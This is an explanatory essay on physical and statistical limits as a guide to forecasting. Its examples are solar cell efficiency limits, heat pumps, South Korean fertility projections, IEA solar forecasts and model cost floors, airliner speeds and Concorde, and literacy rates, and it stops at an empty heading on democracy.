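Solar cells are made from semiconductors such as silicon. An electron in a semiconductor needs a minimum amount of energy, called the band gap, to move freely and carry current. Sunlight arrives as photons, particles of light with different energies. Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, explain that in an ideal cell a photon with less energy than the band gap passes straight through. A photon with more energy frees one electron, which loses the excess as heat in less than a trillionth of a second. Silicon has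 a band gap of 1.12 electronvolts, so half the energy of a 2.24-electronvolt photon is lost as heat.

The choice of material is therefore a compromise. Suppose light consisted of equal numbers of photons with energies of 1, 2 and 3 units. A material with a band gap of 1 would absorb all of them but keep only 1 unit from each, or 3 units out of every 6. A band gap of 3 would also yield 3 units, because the material would absorb only the 3-unit photons. A band gap of 2 would do best, yielding 2 units from each of two photons, or 67% of the energy.

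Two more losses are unavoidable in a real cell. Anything that absorbs light must also emit some, so some of the freed electrons fall back and give off photons that escape. The electrons that reach the wires each deliver less electrical work than the band gap energy. In *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, Shockley and Queisser (1961) calculated the maximum efficiency of an ideal cell in which freed electrons fall back only by emitting light. According to Guillemoles and colleagues, the maximum with the best band gap is 30% if the sun is treated as a simple glowing body at 5,800 K, and 33% for the sunlight that reaches the ground.

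The Shockley–Queisser limit rests on five assumptions, which Guillemoles and colleagues list. The cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it, and each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron. The freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell. Any that fall back to a lower energy state do so only by emitting light, and the contacts collect the rest perfectly. Most real cells fall short of the limit because they don't meet these assumptions. Beating the limit requires getting around at least one assumption in a way that reduces losses.

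For silicon cells the limit is lower, at 29.4%. This figure accounts for Auger recombination, in which an electron falls back and passes its energy to another charge carrier instead of emitting light (Jäger, Tillmann and colleagues, *Perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells*, 2020). In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a cell with an efficiency of 28.29%, which a German institute had verified. That is 96.2% of the theoretical limit (Solarserver, *Photovoltaik*, 2026), which leaves room for a relative improvement of only about 4%.

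Progress in silicon solar cells has not slowed as they have approached their efficiency limit. The record rose from 26.6% in 2017 to 26.7% in 2020, then by about 1.6 points in the next six years. The latest record is LONGi's third of 2026, according to PV Tech's *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*. The recent trend therefore did not show how little room was left. The limit is a better guide here because it comes from the physics of silicon.

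Solar cells are now so close to the limit that the method of measurement matters. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports that a large LONGi cell reached 28.1% when the testers shaded its edges, while a different LONGi cell reached 27.8% over its total area. This 0.3-point difference is more than a quarter of the gap between the 28.29% record and the limit.

### Stacked cells

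A second material can use some of the energy that the first one wastes. In the example with three kinds of photons, a top layer with a band gap of 2 would collect 2 units from each of the two stronger photons and let the weakest through. A lower layer with a band gap of 1 would then collect 1 unit from that photon. Together they would collect 5 units out of 6, or 83%, compared with 67% for the best single material. A combined-cycle plant similarly improves on a single engine by using the waste heat from one stage to run another.

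In the tandem cells closest to mass production, the lower layer is silicon and the upper one is a perovskite, a type of crystal whose band gap chemists can adjust. *Detailed-balance efficiency limits of two-terminal perovskite/silicon tandem solar cells* (Neder, Tabernig and Polman, 2020) gives a theoretical limit of 45.1% for this combination, which is somewhat high because it leaves out Auger recombination. Jäger and colleagues cite about 44%, and LONGi (2026) uses 43%.

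Two layers wired in series must carry the same current, which makes the limit harder to approach. If one layer frees more electrons than the other, the surplus is wasted. The best match requires a perovskite with a band gap of about 1.7 electronvolts, but perovskites above that value often perform poorly. Jäger and colleagues calculated that the requirement is less strict than it seems, because a perovskite layer with surplus electrons gives off light that the silicon below can absorb. With typical measured values, silicon could recover more than half of the surplus.

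Tandem cells have improved much faster than silicon alone. In 2017 their record was 26.4%, slightly below silicon's. *The Sobering Reality of Perovskite/Si Tandem Solar Cells under Realistic Operating Conditions* (2017) simulated outdoor conditions and argued that even a tandem made from the best available cells would beat silicon by less than 1.5 percentage points, largely because the contacts absorbed too much light. The tandem record then rose to 29.15% by 2020 and 33.9% in November 2023. In July 2026 LONGi announced 35.5%, certified by the European Solar Test Installation. pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026) reports a similar result from a competitor.

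The 2017 warning still partly holds, because laboratories test cells at a fixed temperature and under a standard spectrum, while the colour of real daylight changes and upsets the balance between the layers. The advantage of tandems over silicon also shrinks in full-sized products. In the efficiency tables that pv magazine describes, the best large tandem module reached 29.4%, only 3 percentage points more than the best silicon module of similar size. These records also don't measure durability, which has been a persistent problem for perovskites.

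The best tandem cell is 35.5% efficient, more than the Shockley–Queisser limit allows for any single material. That limit doesn't apply to the tandem cell, which uses two materials. More layers raise the limit further. Wikipedia's *Shockley–Queisser limit* gives 68.7% for an infinite stack in normal sunlight and 86.8% if lenses or mirrors concentrate the light. A cell with four materials reached 47.6% under concentrated light in 2022.

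The table compares the latest records with each of these limits.

| Conditions | Theoretical limit | Silicon record (28.29%) as a share of it | Tandem record (35.5%) as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon alone | 29.4% | 96% | does not apply |
| Perovskite on silicon | 45.1% | 63% | 79% |
| Infinite stack, normal sunlight | 68.7% | 41% | 52% |
| Infinite stack, concentrated sunlight | 86.8% | 33% | 41% |

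Hanson's statement that solar cells now reach half or more of their theoretical maximum is true of only some rows. The more general limits are less informative for forecasting the next decade, since nobody can build an infinite stack and each extra layer adds cost. But they are safer ceilings for the long run, because a forecast based on the 29.4% limit fails as soon as manufacturers add a second material.

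Whichever row a forecaster chooses, efficiency can't grow by as large a factor as it already has. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, with an efficiency of about 6%. The tandem record of 35.5% is almost six times as high, but going from there to the 86.8% limit would multiply efficiency by only 2.4. The price of solar power has changed far more than its efficiency, however, and none of these limits applies to price.

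Some panels also produce more energy without a higher rated efficiency. Two-sided panels collect light that the ground reflects onto their backs. Jäger and colleagues cite power plants in which such panels yielded over 20% more energy in a year than one-sided panels in a plant of similar size. With a 20% higher yield, a two-sided silicon panel rated at 25% efficiency would produce as much as a one-sided panel rated at 30%, which is above silicon's limit. The two-sided panel would do this without exceeding the limit because it receives more light.

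### Heat pumps

Electric heaters have turned practically all of their electricity into heat since they were invented, which left almost no room for improvement by that measure. Yet a typical heat pump delivers three or four units of heat to a house for each unit of electricity.

A heat pump works like a refrigerator that cools the outdoors. Fluid in the outdoor pipes is colder than the outside air, so it absorbs heat and evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the rooms. The vapour condenses indoors, releasing its heat, and the liquid flows back outside through a valve that lowers its pressure. If the house receives 3.5 units of heat for one unit of electricity, the other 2.5 came from the outside air.

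This is Carnot's engine running backwards, so the same argument limits it. The most heat that a pump can deliver per unit of work is

T_hot / (T_hot − T_cold)

which is one divided by Carnot's limit for an engine between the same temperatures. If the air outside is at 0 °C and the heating system needs 35 °C, the maximum is 308/35, or 8.8 units. If the radiators need 55 °C, it falls to 328/55, or 6.0. A small temperature difference is bad for an engine but good for a heat pump. An engine between 0 °C and 35 °C could turn at most 11% of its heat into work.

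The same reasoning applies to heating with gas. A good boiler puts about 95% of the heat from its fuel into the house, so cutting its losses further would gain little. But a power station that turns 64% of the heat into electricity could run a heat pump that delivers 3.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. The house would then receive 2.2 units for each unit of heat from the fuel, before losses in the power lines. With an ideal engine at 1,600 °C and an ideal heat pump heating the house to 35 °C, it would receive about 7.4 units, so the boiler achieves only 13% of this physical limit.

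The 100% limit on turning electricity into heat was thus correct, but it was a poor guide to how much warmth people could get from electricity. People wanted a warm room, and making new heat is only one way to get one; insulation is another. If a house loses half as much heat through its walls, the same heat pump can keep it warm with half the electricity, and no formula for engine efficiency limits that improvement.

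The physics that limits engines also limits heat pumps, so heat pumps don't show that engineers can always find a way around a physical limit. A heat pump doesn't help an engine either, since raising heat back to a high temperature takes at least as much work as the engine could get from it.

Long before heat pumps became common, a forecaster could have found the better measure, which is how much heat a unit of work can bring into a room rather than how much of the work turns into heat. Kelvin proposed heating buildings with heat pumps in 1852, and the theory that limits engines already gave the amount of heat a perfect pump could deliver per unit of work.

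## Birth rates and solar power: official forecasts of levelling off

Nobody has derived the lowest birth rate a country can have, or the largest number of solar panels the world will install in a year, the way Carnot derived the limit on an engine's efficiency from how heat behaves. Official bodies still had to forecast both, and edition after edition of their forecasts showed the trend levelling off soon after the latest data. The writer Scott Alexander mocks this pattern in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

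### The total fertility rate

The total fertility rate for a given year is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if she had them at that year's birth rate for each age. Demographers calculate it by adding up the birth rates for every age. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives South Korea's 2025 rates as 21.2 births per 1,000 women aged 25 to 29, 73.1 at ages 30 to 34 and 52.1 at ages 35 to 39. A woman spends five years in each group, so these three groups contribute 0.73 children to the national rate of 0.80. A rate of about 2.1, called replacement level, keeps a population the same size in the long run if nobody migrates.

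Like period life expectancy, the total fertility rate describes a calendar year rather than anyone's life, and it is misleading when people change the age at which they have children. Suppose every woman has exactly one child, but the average age of mothers rises by 0.2 years each year. Births that would have occurred over ten years are then spread over 12.5, and the rate is 0.8 for as long as the average age keeps rising at that pace.

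### How the United Nations projected fertility

The United Nations Population Division projects fertility for every country and revises its figures every few years. The main projection in its 2000 revision assumed that fertility would settle at about 2.1 children per woman in most developing countries and rise back towards replacement level in rich countries where it was already lower.

There is some logic to expecting birth rates to return to replacement level. A population that stays below that level forever dies out, and one that stays above it grows without end, so a population that lasts must average close to replacement over a very long period. But this argument gives no date for a recovery, and couples don't choose their family size to keep the population stable.

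In March 2002 a meeting of experts endorsed the Division's proposal to allow for fertility below replacement level in that year's revision, according to the Population Reference Bureau (2002). Since the 2010 revision the Division has used a statistical model. For countries where fertility is still falling from a high level, the model builds the pace of decline from two logistic functions and estimates it from the country's own history and the pattern in all other countries. After the decline, it uses an equation of the form

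next rate = μ + ρ × (current rate − μ) + random variation

where μ is the long-run level and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that remains after each step. In the original version, μ was replacement level.

The random term produces a range of possible futures, which conveys the uncertainty better than a single line, but the middle of the range still moves toward μ. If μ is 2.1 and a tenth of the gap closes every five years, a country with a rate of 0.7 rises to 1.6 after fifty years. If μ is 1.3, the same country reaches only 1.1. The forecast of a recovery therefore depends heavily on μ, and a country whose fertility has never recovered provides little evidence about what μ should be.

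The UN has since lowered its forecast for South Korea's fertility rate. Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* reports that the UN now assumes the rate will rise from 0.7 births per woman to 1 by mid-century and 1.3 by 2100.

### South Korea and other countries

South Korea's fertility rate fell from 6.33 in the late 1950s to 1.70 in the early 1990s, according to the UN Population Division's *Replacement Migration*. The UN's 1998 revision nevertheless projected that the country's population would grow until 2035, but the population started to shrink in 2020.

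The projected number of children shows the error more directly. The 1998 revision put South Korea's population under 15 at 10.1 million in 2000, 9.0 million in 2025 and 8.2 million in 2050, a decline of only 18% in fifty years. The 2025 figure averages nearly 600,000 children for each year of age, but the country recorded 254,300 births in 2025.

South Korea's statisticians also expected too many births. According to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*, Statistics Korea's projection for 2010 to 2060 put the 2022 fertility rate at 1.37, or 1.00 in its low variant. The actual rate in 2023 was 0.72.

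The US Census Bureau, which makes separate projections, had likewise assumed that South Korean fertility would stop falling and gradually rise. *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (2024) explains that the Bureau dropped this assumption in November 2024 because it saw no sign of a rebound. Instead, it held the rate constant at its 2024 estimate of 0.68, as a compromise between further decline and recovery. But monthly births had already been rising since July, and the rate for 2024 turned out to be 0.75.

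In the same update, the Bureau lowered its fertility rates for Canada and Cuba, where fertility had fallen faster than projected. It raised its 2024 rate to 3.9 for Côte d'Ivoire, where fertility had fallen more slowly than expected. Forecasts can therefore be too high or too low, although all three countries with low fertility had fewer births than the Bureau expected.

Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) finds that successive UN projections matched outcomes poorly in countries where fertility fell by the largest proportion between 2010 and 2019. This is a harsh test, because almost any forecast will look too high in countries chosen for their unusually large declines. Castiglioni, Dalla-Zuanna and Tanturri provide broader evidence in *Are demographic indicators really converging in post-transitional countries*. They compared UN forecasts with data from the last half-century and found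 that countries that have completed the change from high to low birth and death rates are not converging as the forecasts assumed.

The UN's record on total world population is much better. Our World in Data finds that most of its projections were within 1% to 2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. Total population is easier to project because most of the people who will be alive in ten or twenty years have already been born, and errors for different countries partly cancel out. A wrong assumption about fertility causes larger errors in later decades, because it also changes the number of future parents.

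### South Korea's recovery

South Korea's fertility rate reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.09 from a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Births had risen year on year for 27 months in a row. They were up 14.3% in the first nine months of 2026, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981.

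Officials attribute the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more favourable attitudes to having children. Having more potential mothers raises the number of births but has little effect on the fertility rate, which is calculated per woman. Births rose by 12.1% in the third quarter and the fertility rate by about 11%, so most of the increase came from women having children at a higher rate.

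Some of these may be births that women had put off. Between 2020 and 2025 the birth rate fell from 30.6 to 21.2 per 1,000 among women aged 25 to 29, but rose from 42.3 to 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39. The average age of mothers rose by 0.2 years in 2025, as in the example of women who each have one child. If the same correction applies, the 2025 rate of 0.80 corresponds to about one child per woman, which is still less than half of replacement level. This estimate is rough, because the average age also depends on how many births are second or third children.

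Fertility in a very large population can fall well below South Korea's 2023 low of 0.72. Seoul's rate was about 0.55 that year and still only 0.63 in 2025. No one has identified anything that would have stopped the rest of the country from reaching similar rates, so there is no good reason to treat 0.72 as a floor.

A short fluctuation is harder to rule out. Births also jumped in 2007, a lucky year in the Chinese zodiac, and fertility later fell to new lows. The current rise has lasted more than a year. But marriages, which tend to predict births, fell by 0.8% in the third quarter of 2026, their first decline in 11 quarters, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range*. Officials think couples are delaying registration to qualify for a marriage subsidy that starts in 2027, and KBS World's *S. Korea’s Q3 Fertility Rate Hits 0.9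 as Births Reach 7-Year High* reports their view that the overall trend has not turned down.

For now this is a small reversal, which has only brought fertility back to about its 2019 level of 0.92. Whether it lasts will depend partly on whether women now in their late twenties later have the children they are not having yet. If it does last, the UN may have overcorrected. It forecast that fertility would take until mid-century to rise from 0.7 to 1, and South Korea has already covered about two thirds of that rise.

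### The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the late 2010s, its central scenario assumed that governments would keep to their existing and announced policies. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that in the 2018 edition's central scenario, annual solar additions fell to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035 before growing again.

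Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plots the forecasts in successive editions against actual installations. Each edition started from the latest figure for annual additions, which was higher than the one before, and projected that additions would stay roughly flat. With flat additions, total capacity grows in a straight line, as a logistic curve roughly does around its inflection point. Each edition in effect placed that point at the present, as curves fitted to early data also tend to do.

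The table compares three expectations with what happened. The forecast by Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, comes from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

| Forecast or scenario | Expected annual additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| IEA central scenario, 2018 | falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 109 GW in 2019 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | no more than 120–125 GW through 2024 | about 135 GW in 2020 |
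| IEA market forecast, 2020 | just over 90 GW in 2020 | about 135 GW in 2020 |

Additions have kept growing since then, and industry estimates for 2024 are around 600 GW, more than six times the 2018 scenario's figure for 2035.

The agency says its scenarios show what would happen if governments did only what they had already announced, and that it never offered them as predictions. Governments often went on to do more. On this view, comparing a scenario with the outcome tests a claim the agency did not make.

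That defence is inadequate because policy was not the only thing that changed. The energy researcher Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, his analysis of the 2017 and 2018 editions, that installations had grown rapidly under the existing policies, so keeping those policies gave no reason for growth to stop. Flat additions also fit badly with falling costs. Historically, the cost of solar panels has dropped by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world starts with 500 GW and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. Cumulative production then more than quadruples and costs fall by 40% to 50%, yet annual installations stay the same. Koomey suspects that the agency's model had built-in caps on how much wind and solar power it could use. He and his colleagues had found several layers of such caps on wind power in a US government model.

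The defence also doesn't cover the agency's short-term market forecasts, which are meant as predictions. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* reports that in 2020 the agency expected additions to fall from 109 GW to just over 90 GW. Additions instead rose by about a quarter, although the pandemic had made a fall seem likely. Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that in May 2021 the agency raised its six-month-old forecast for the growth of wind and solar by 25%. Commercial forecasters who had no need to hold policy constant made similar mistakes. BloombergNEF, for example, predicted in 2019 that the world would add 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised this range to 160 to 209 GW.

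### Floor costs in energy models

Many of the models that inform climate policy contain a more explicit assumed limit. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate, often calculate the cost of a technology by Wright's law:

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−ω)

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) estimate that ω is 0.319 for solar electricity. At that value, each doubling of production cuts its cost by 1 − 2^(−0.319), or about 20%.

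Wright's law can make these models unstable. When panels get cheaper, the model installs more of them, which makes them cheaper again. A model that includes these future price falls in its calculations may add solar power faster than any real society could build it. Modellers therefore limit the speed of construction and set a floor cost, below which the technology's price can never fall.

Way and colleagues list 22 floor costs for solar systems published between 1997 and 2020. The table gives some of them, each with the average price of an installed system in the year it was published. All figures are in 2020 dollars per kilowatt.

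| Year | Model | Assumed floor | Average price that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | MESSAGE | 1,784 | 17,038 |
| 2000 | POLES | 2,498 | 13,465 |
| 2009 | TIMES-G5 | 3,123 | 5,112 |
| 2014 | POLES | 1,444 or 2,626 | 2,393 |
| 2017 | GCAM | 1,995 | 1,432 |
| 2018 | POLES | 675 | 1,223 |
| 2020 | REMIND | 491 | 883 |

Two floors, the higher POLES value of 2014 and the GCAM value of 2017, were already above the average price when they appeared. By 2020 the average price had fallen to $883, below 10 of the 22 floors, and the cheapest 5% of systems cost $572 or less, below 17 of them. Modellers usually responded by lowering the floor. Because many models slow the fall in costs as they near the floor, a floor that is too high can distort a projection long before prices reach it.

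Way and colleagues found no hard evidence for the chosen values and think that most came from expert judgement. One justification was that learning slows as a technology matures, but they saw no obvious sign of this in a database of more than 100 technologies. The limits on solar cell efficiency don't set a price floor, since prices can fall in other ways.

Across 2,905 model scenarios, the cost of solar systems was projected to fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall as large as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Way and colleagues think overly strict constraints are probably an important reason for the error. They leave it to others to rerun the models with looser constraints, so how much of the error the floors explain is unknown.

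Their own method applies Wright's law without a cost floor and adds a margin of error based on how much costs have fluctuated. In tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. The method forecasts costs for a given amount of construction, but not how much people will build.

Some floor must exist, because materials, land and labour are never free. Way and colleagues accept that fuel made from crops may have one, since farmers can sell food instead if the price of fuel drops too low. They argue that processing matters more than raw materials to the cost of solar panels, and processing has kept getting cheaper. They estimate that solar electricity will cost roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world builds it quickly, compared with $57 in 2020. The lower end leaves very little to pay for land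 and labour, but that is no reason to think any of the floors in the table was right.

### A limit's existence, date and level

The UN and the IEA repeatedly updated the starting points of their forecasts but assumed each time that the trend was about to level off. Both trends do have limits by definition, since fertility cannot fall below zero and the world cannot use more solar power than it needs.

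These limits are a poor guide to when a slowdown will come. By the Census Bureau's estimates, South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.2 births per woman in 2014 to 0.68 in 2024. If it had kept falling by the same amount each year, it would have reached zero in about 2037, so the decline had to slow before then. But it could have kept falling by the same percentage each year, to 0.39 by 2034, without ever reaching zero.

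Solar energy has grown by an average of 44% a year for three decades. If it met 1% of the world's energy needs, and those needs grew by 2% a year, solar growing at 44% would meet all of them in about 13 years, so its growth would have to slow within that time. Like Moore's argument about the chip industry, this calculation gives a latest date for the slowdown but doesn't show that it will start this year. Way and colleagues reject floor costs, but they also assume that solar construction will slow once solar power dominates the energy system.

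If South Korea's recovery lasts, the UN was right that the decline would end. But fertility began to rise more than twenty years later than the 2000 revision expected, and from about a third of replacement level. The level matters most in the long run, because with 2.1 children per woman each generation is as large as the one before, while with 0.72 it is about a third as large. Two forecasters could agree that fertility would level off and still disagree about whether South Korea would keep its population or lose most of it.

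## Travel speed, literacy and democracy: a stall, a saturation and a reversal

South Korean fertility kept falling, and solar power kept growing, long after official forecasters expected them to level off. Other trends do stop, sometimes far short of any physical limit. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 550 miles an hour, and its successors are hardly any faster.

### Speed records

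The record for each new type of engine shows how quickly flight once accelerated.

| Engine | Aircraft and year | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engine and propeller | Messerschmitt Me 209, 1939 | 469 |
| Turbojet | Gloster Meteor, 1945 | 606 |
| Turbojet with afterburner | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 1,132 |
| Turbojet with afterburner | Lockheed YF-12, 1965 | 2,070 |
| Turbojet with afterburner | Lockheed SR-71, 1976 | 2,193 |
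| Rocket | North American X-15, 1967 | 4,520 |

The SR-71, an American spy plane, still holds the speed record for a crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. The record is 3,529.56 km/h, according to *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* from the FAI, the world governing body for air sports. A change in the rules has since retired that category of record, but nobody has flown faster in an official attempt. According to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*, several pilots flew the SR-71 faster on other occasions.

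Accounts differ about the SR-71's engine, the J58. Astral Codex Ten says that the last generation of record-breaking aircraft used ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. The FAI classes the J58 as a turbojet. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to squeeze the incoming air, while the J58 had a compressor and a turbine. At high speed, however, tubes carried some of the air around the later stages of the engine to the afterburner, so the J58 worked partly like a ramjet.

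The distinction affects what kind of limit the record represents. Ramjets can work at about five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), so 3,500 km/h is not their limit. The SR-71 was limited by the heat of the air entering its compressor. When an aircraft brings air to rest, the air's temperature in kelvin rises to

T = T_air × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where *M* is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere the air is at about 217 K, or −56 °C. At Mach 0.85 it warms to −25 °C, at Mach 2 to about 117 °C and at Mach 3.2 to 388 °C. The J58 could take air at up to about 427 °C.

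That was a design limit. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly Mach 10 with an engine that had no compressor, though only for about ten seconds. Astral Codex Ten's other explanation, that nobody had enough economic reason to build something better, is more convincing. Satellites had also taken over much of the SR-71's work.

### Why airliners stayed at 550 miles an hour

The economist Robert Gordon remarked that travel could speed up from the horse's 6 miles an hour to the 707's 550 "only once" (quoted in Physics Today's *Is innovation inevitably slowing down, rendering economic growth prospects “dismal”?*, 2013). That was a 92-fold rise, and few people in the middle of the twentieth century expected it to end there. In *Where To?* (1952), the novelist Robert Heinlein argued that technical progress would keep accelerating. He predicted that by 2000 it would be commonplace to travel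 at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile. In 2000 only Concorde flew that fast, and a ticket cost more than a dollar a mile.

Extending the trend in airliner speeds would have given a much worse forecast. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and speeds rose by 4.7% a year from then until the 707. Had that rate continued, airliners would now fly at more than 12,000 miles an hour.

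Platt's 1965 judgement that the acceleration of travel was over has held up better. His argument that further savings in time would matter less to people comes closer to explaining why the acceleration ended than the physical limit he mentioned, orbital speed. That limit had little to do with it, since airliner speeds levelled off at about 3% of orbital speed.

Most large airliners now cruise at Mach 0.78 to 0.85, or about 515 to 560 miles an hour. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it moves faster than sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form on the wing and drag rises steeply. An aircraft can fly beyond this region, but it needs much more fuel:

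fuel per mile = weight × fuel per hour per unit of thrust / (speed × lift-to-drag ratio)

Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747, but its lift-to-drag ratio was about 7, compared with 17. These two differences almost cancelled out in their effect on fuel use per mile. But Concorde's engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, so it used nearly twice as much fuel per mile for each tonne of aircraft. With about 100 seats, it also weighed about twice as much per passenger, so it needed roughly four times as much fuel to carry each passenger a mile.

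Even a small increase in speed proved hard to sell. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, and Boeing instead built the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85. Between 1970 and 2019 the fuel that new jets burned per passenger-kilometre fell by about 40%, but this did not help passengers arrive sooner. Airliners improved by a different measure, much as chip designers added cores when clock speeds stopped rising.

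### Concorde's retirement as a partial reversal

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about 1,350 miles an hour. A flight from New York to London took just under 3.5 hours in 1977, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), and the same trip now takes about 7.

Concorde's shock waves reached the ground as a sonic boom, a sudden rise in air pressure of about 2 pounds per square foot. According to Aerospace America, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after military flights drew complaints about annoyance and damage. This limited Concorde mainly to ocean routes. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, so the manufacturers could not spread their development costs over many sales. Air France and British Airways retired the fleet after a fatal crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the attacks of September 2001.

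One way to measure a reversal is the share of the earlier rise that it undoes:

share undone = (peak − latest) / (peak − start)

If the rise in travel speed is measured from the horse at 6 miles an hour to Concorde at 1,350, the fall to the latest value of 560 has undone 59% of it. Measured in logarithms of speed, the share undone is only 16%. Logarithms suit travel better because each halving of journey time counts equally, whereas on the plain scale the step from 560 to 1,350 counts for more than the whole rise from the horse to the jet.

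The retreat affected few people on either scale. Concorde raised the top speed available to passengers without changing how most of them travelled, and the ordinary jets they used are as fast as before. Engineers still know how to build a supersonic airliner, so supersonic passenger travel could return if someone finds a way to pay for it.

### Supersonic projects in late 2026

The leading attempt to revive supersonic travel is Overture, a planned airliner from the American company Boom Supersonic. It would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. New Atlas reports that airlines have placed 130 orders and pre-orders. Rolls-Royce withdrew as engine partner in 2022 and other large manufacturers declined, so Boom is building its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. Boom had aimed to start passenger service in 2029, but its founder now says Overture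 could be a year or two late.

Boom plans to use the same core in power turbines for data centres and to fund the airliner with the sales. A customer that had ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion dropped the deal in September. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* predicts supersonic flights across the Atlantic in the early to mid 2030s, but notes that the head of United, one of Overture's customers, puts the odds at 50-50. Boeing and Airbus are not taking part.

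The US ban on supersonic flight over land is still in force. A June 2025 executive order directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal it by that December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The proposal would allow supersonic flights whose boom at ground level is no stronger than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA still has to propose noise standards for take-off and landing and aims to complete both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require a similar change, but the Senate has not voted on it.

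Aircraft can meet the proposed limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which Boom demonstrated with a small test aircraft in February 2025. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, at about 340 metres per second near the ground and 295 at cruising height. The difference bends shock waves upward as they descend. In still air they never reach the ground if the aircraft flies more slowly than sound travels there, which means below

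340 / 295 = Mach 1.15

A rule based on Mach cutoff would let airliners fly over land at about 760 miles an hour, roughly a third faster than today's jets but much slower than Concorde flew over the ocean.

NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom by changing the shape of the aircraft, which could allow higher speeds. Its experimental X-59 first flew faster than sound in June 2026 and reached Mach 1.53 in September, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). NASA has not finished testing how loud the X-59 is.

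### Literacy near 100%

Literacy rates have come much closer to their limit. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, counts people as literate if they can read and write a short, simple statement about their everyday life. Historians roughly estimate that 12% of the world's adults could read in 1820 and 21% in 1900. UNESCO's figures rise from about 56% in 1950 to 70% in 1980 and 88% in 2024.

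The literate share has therefore risen by 76 percentage points since 1820 and can rise by at most 12 more, about a sixth of the past rise. Hanson's argument works as intended for this variable. However, the number of adults who cannot read has not fallen, because the population grew so much. UNESCO counted about 700 million in 1950 and 739 million in 2024.

Literacy in rich countries reached saturation long ago. In the United States, official figures put literacy among people aged 14 and over at 80% in 1870, 89% in 1900, 96% in 1930 and 99.4% in 1979. It rose 9 percentage points in the first thirty years and less than 4 in the last fifty. Measured in log-odds, however, progress sped up, from about 0.02 a year before 1900 to about 0.04 a year after 1930. Schools were removing a growing share of the remaining illiteracy each year, but so little remained that the literacy rate hardly rose.

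Simple literacy then stopped being useful for comparing rich countries, and they began to test how well adults could read. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. On average, 26% scored at Level 1 or below, meaning they could at best understand short texts and find clearly marked information, and 12% reached the top two levels. Average scores ranged from 218 in Chile to 296 in Finland on a 500-point scale.

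These scores can fall while literacy stays close to 100%. In the United States, the share of adults at Level 1 or below rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Over the previous decade, literacy scores improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark. Some of the change may come from differences in who took the tests, but a forecaster who looked only at the literacy rate would have missed it. The limit on literacy is real, but it is a poor guide to how much reading skill can still rise or fall.

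### Counting democracies and counting people

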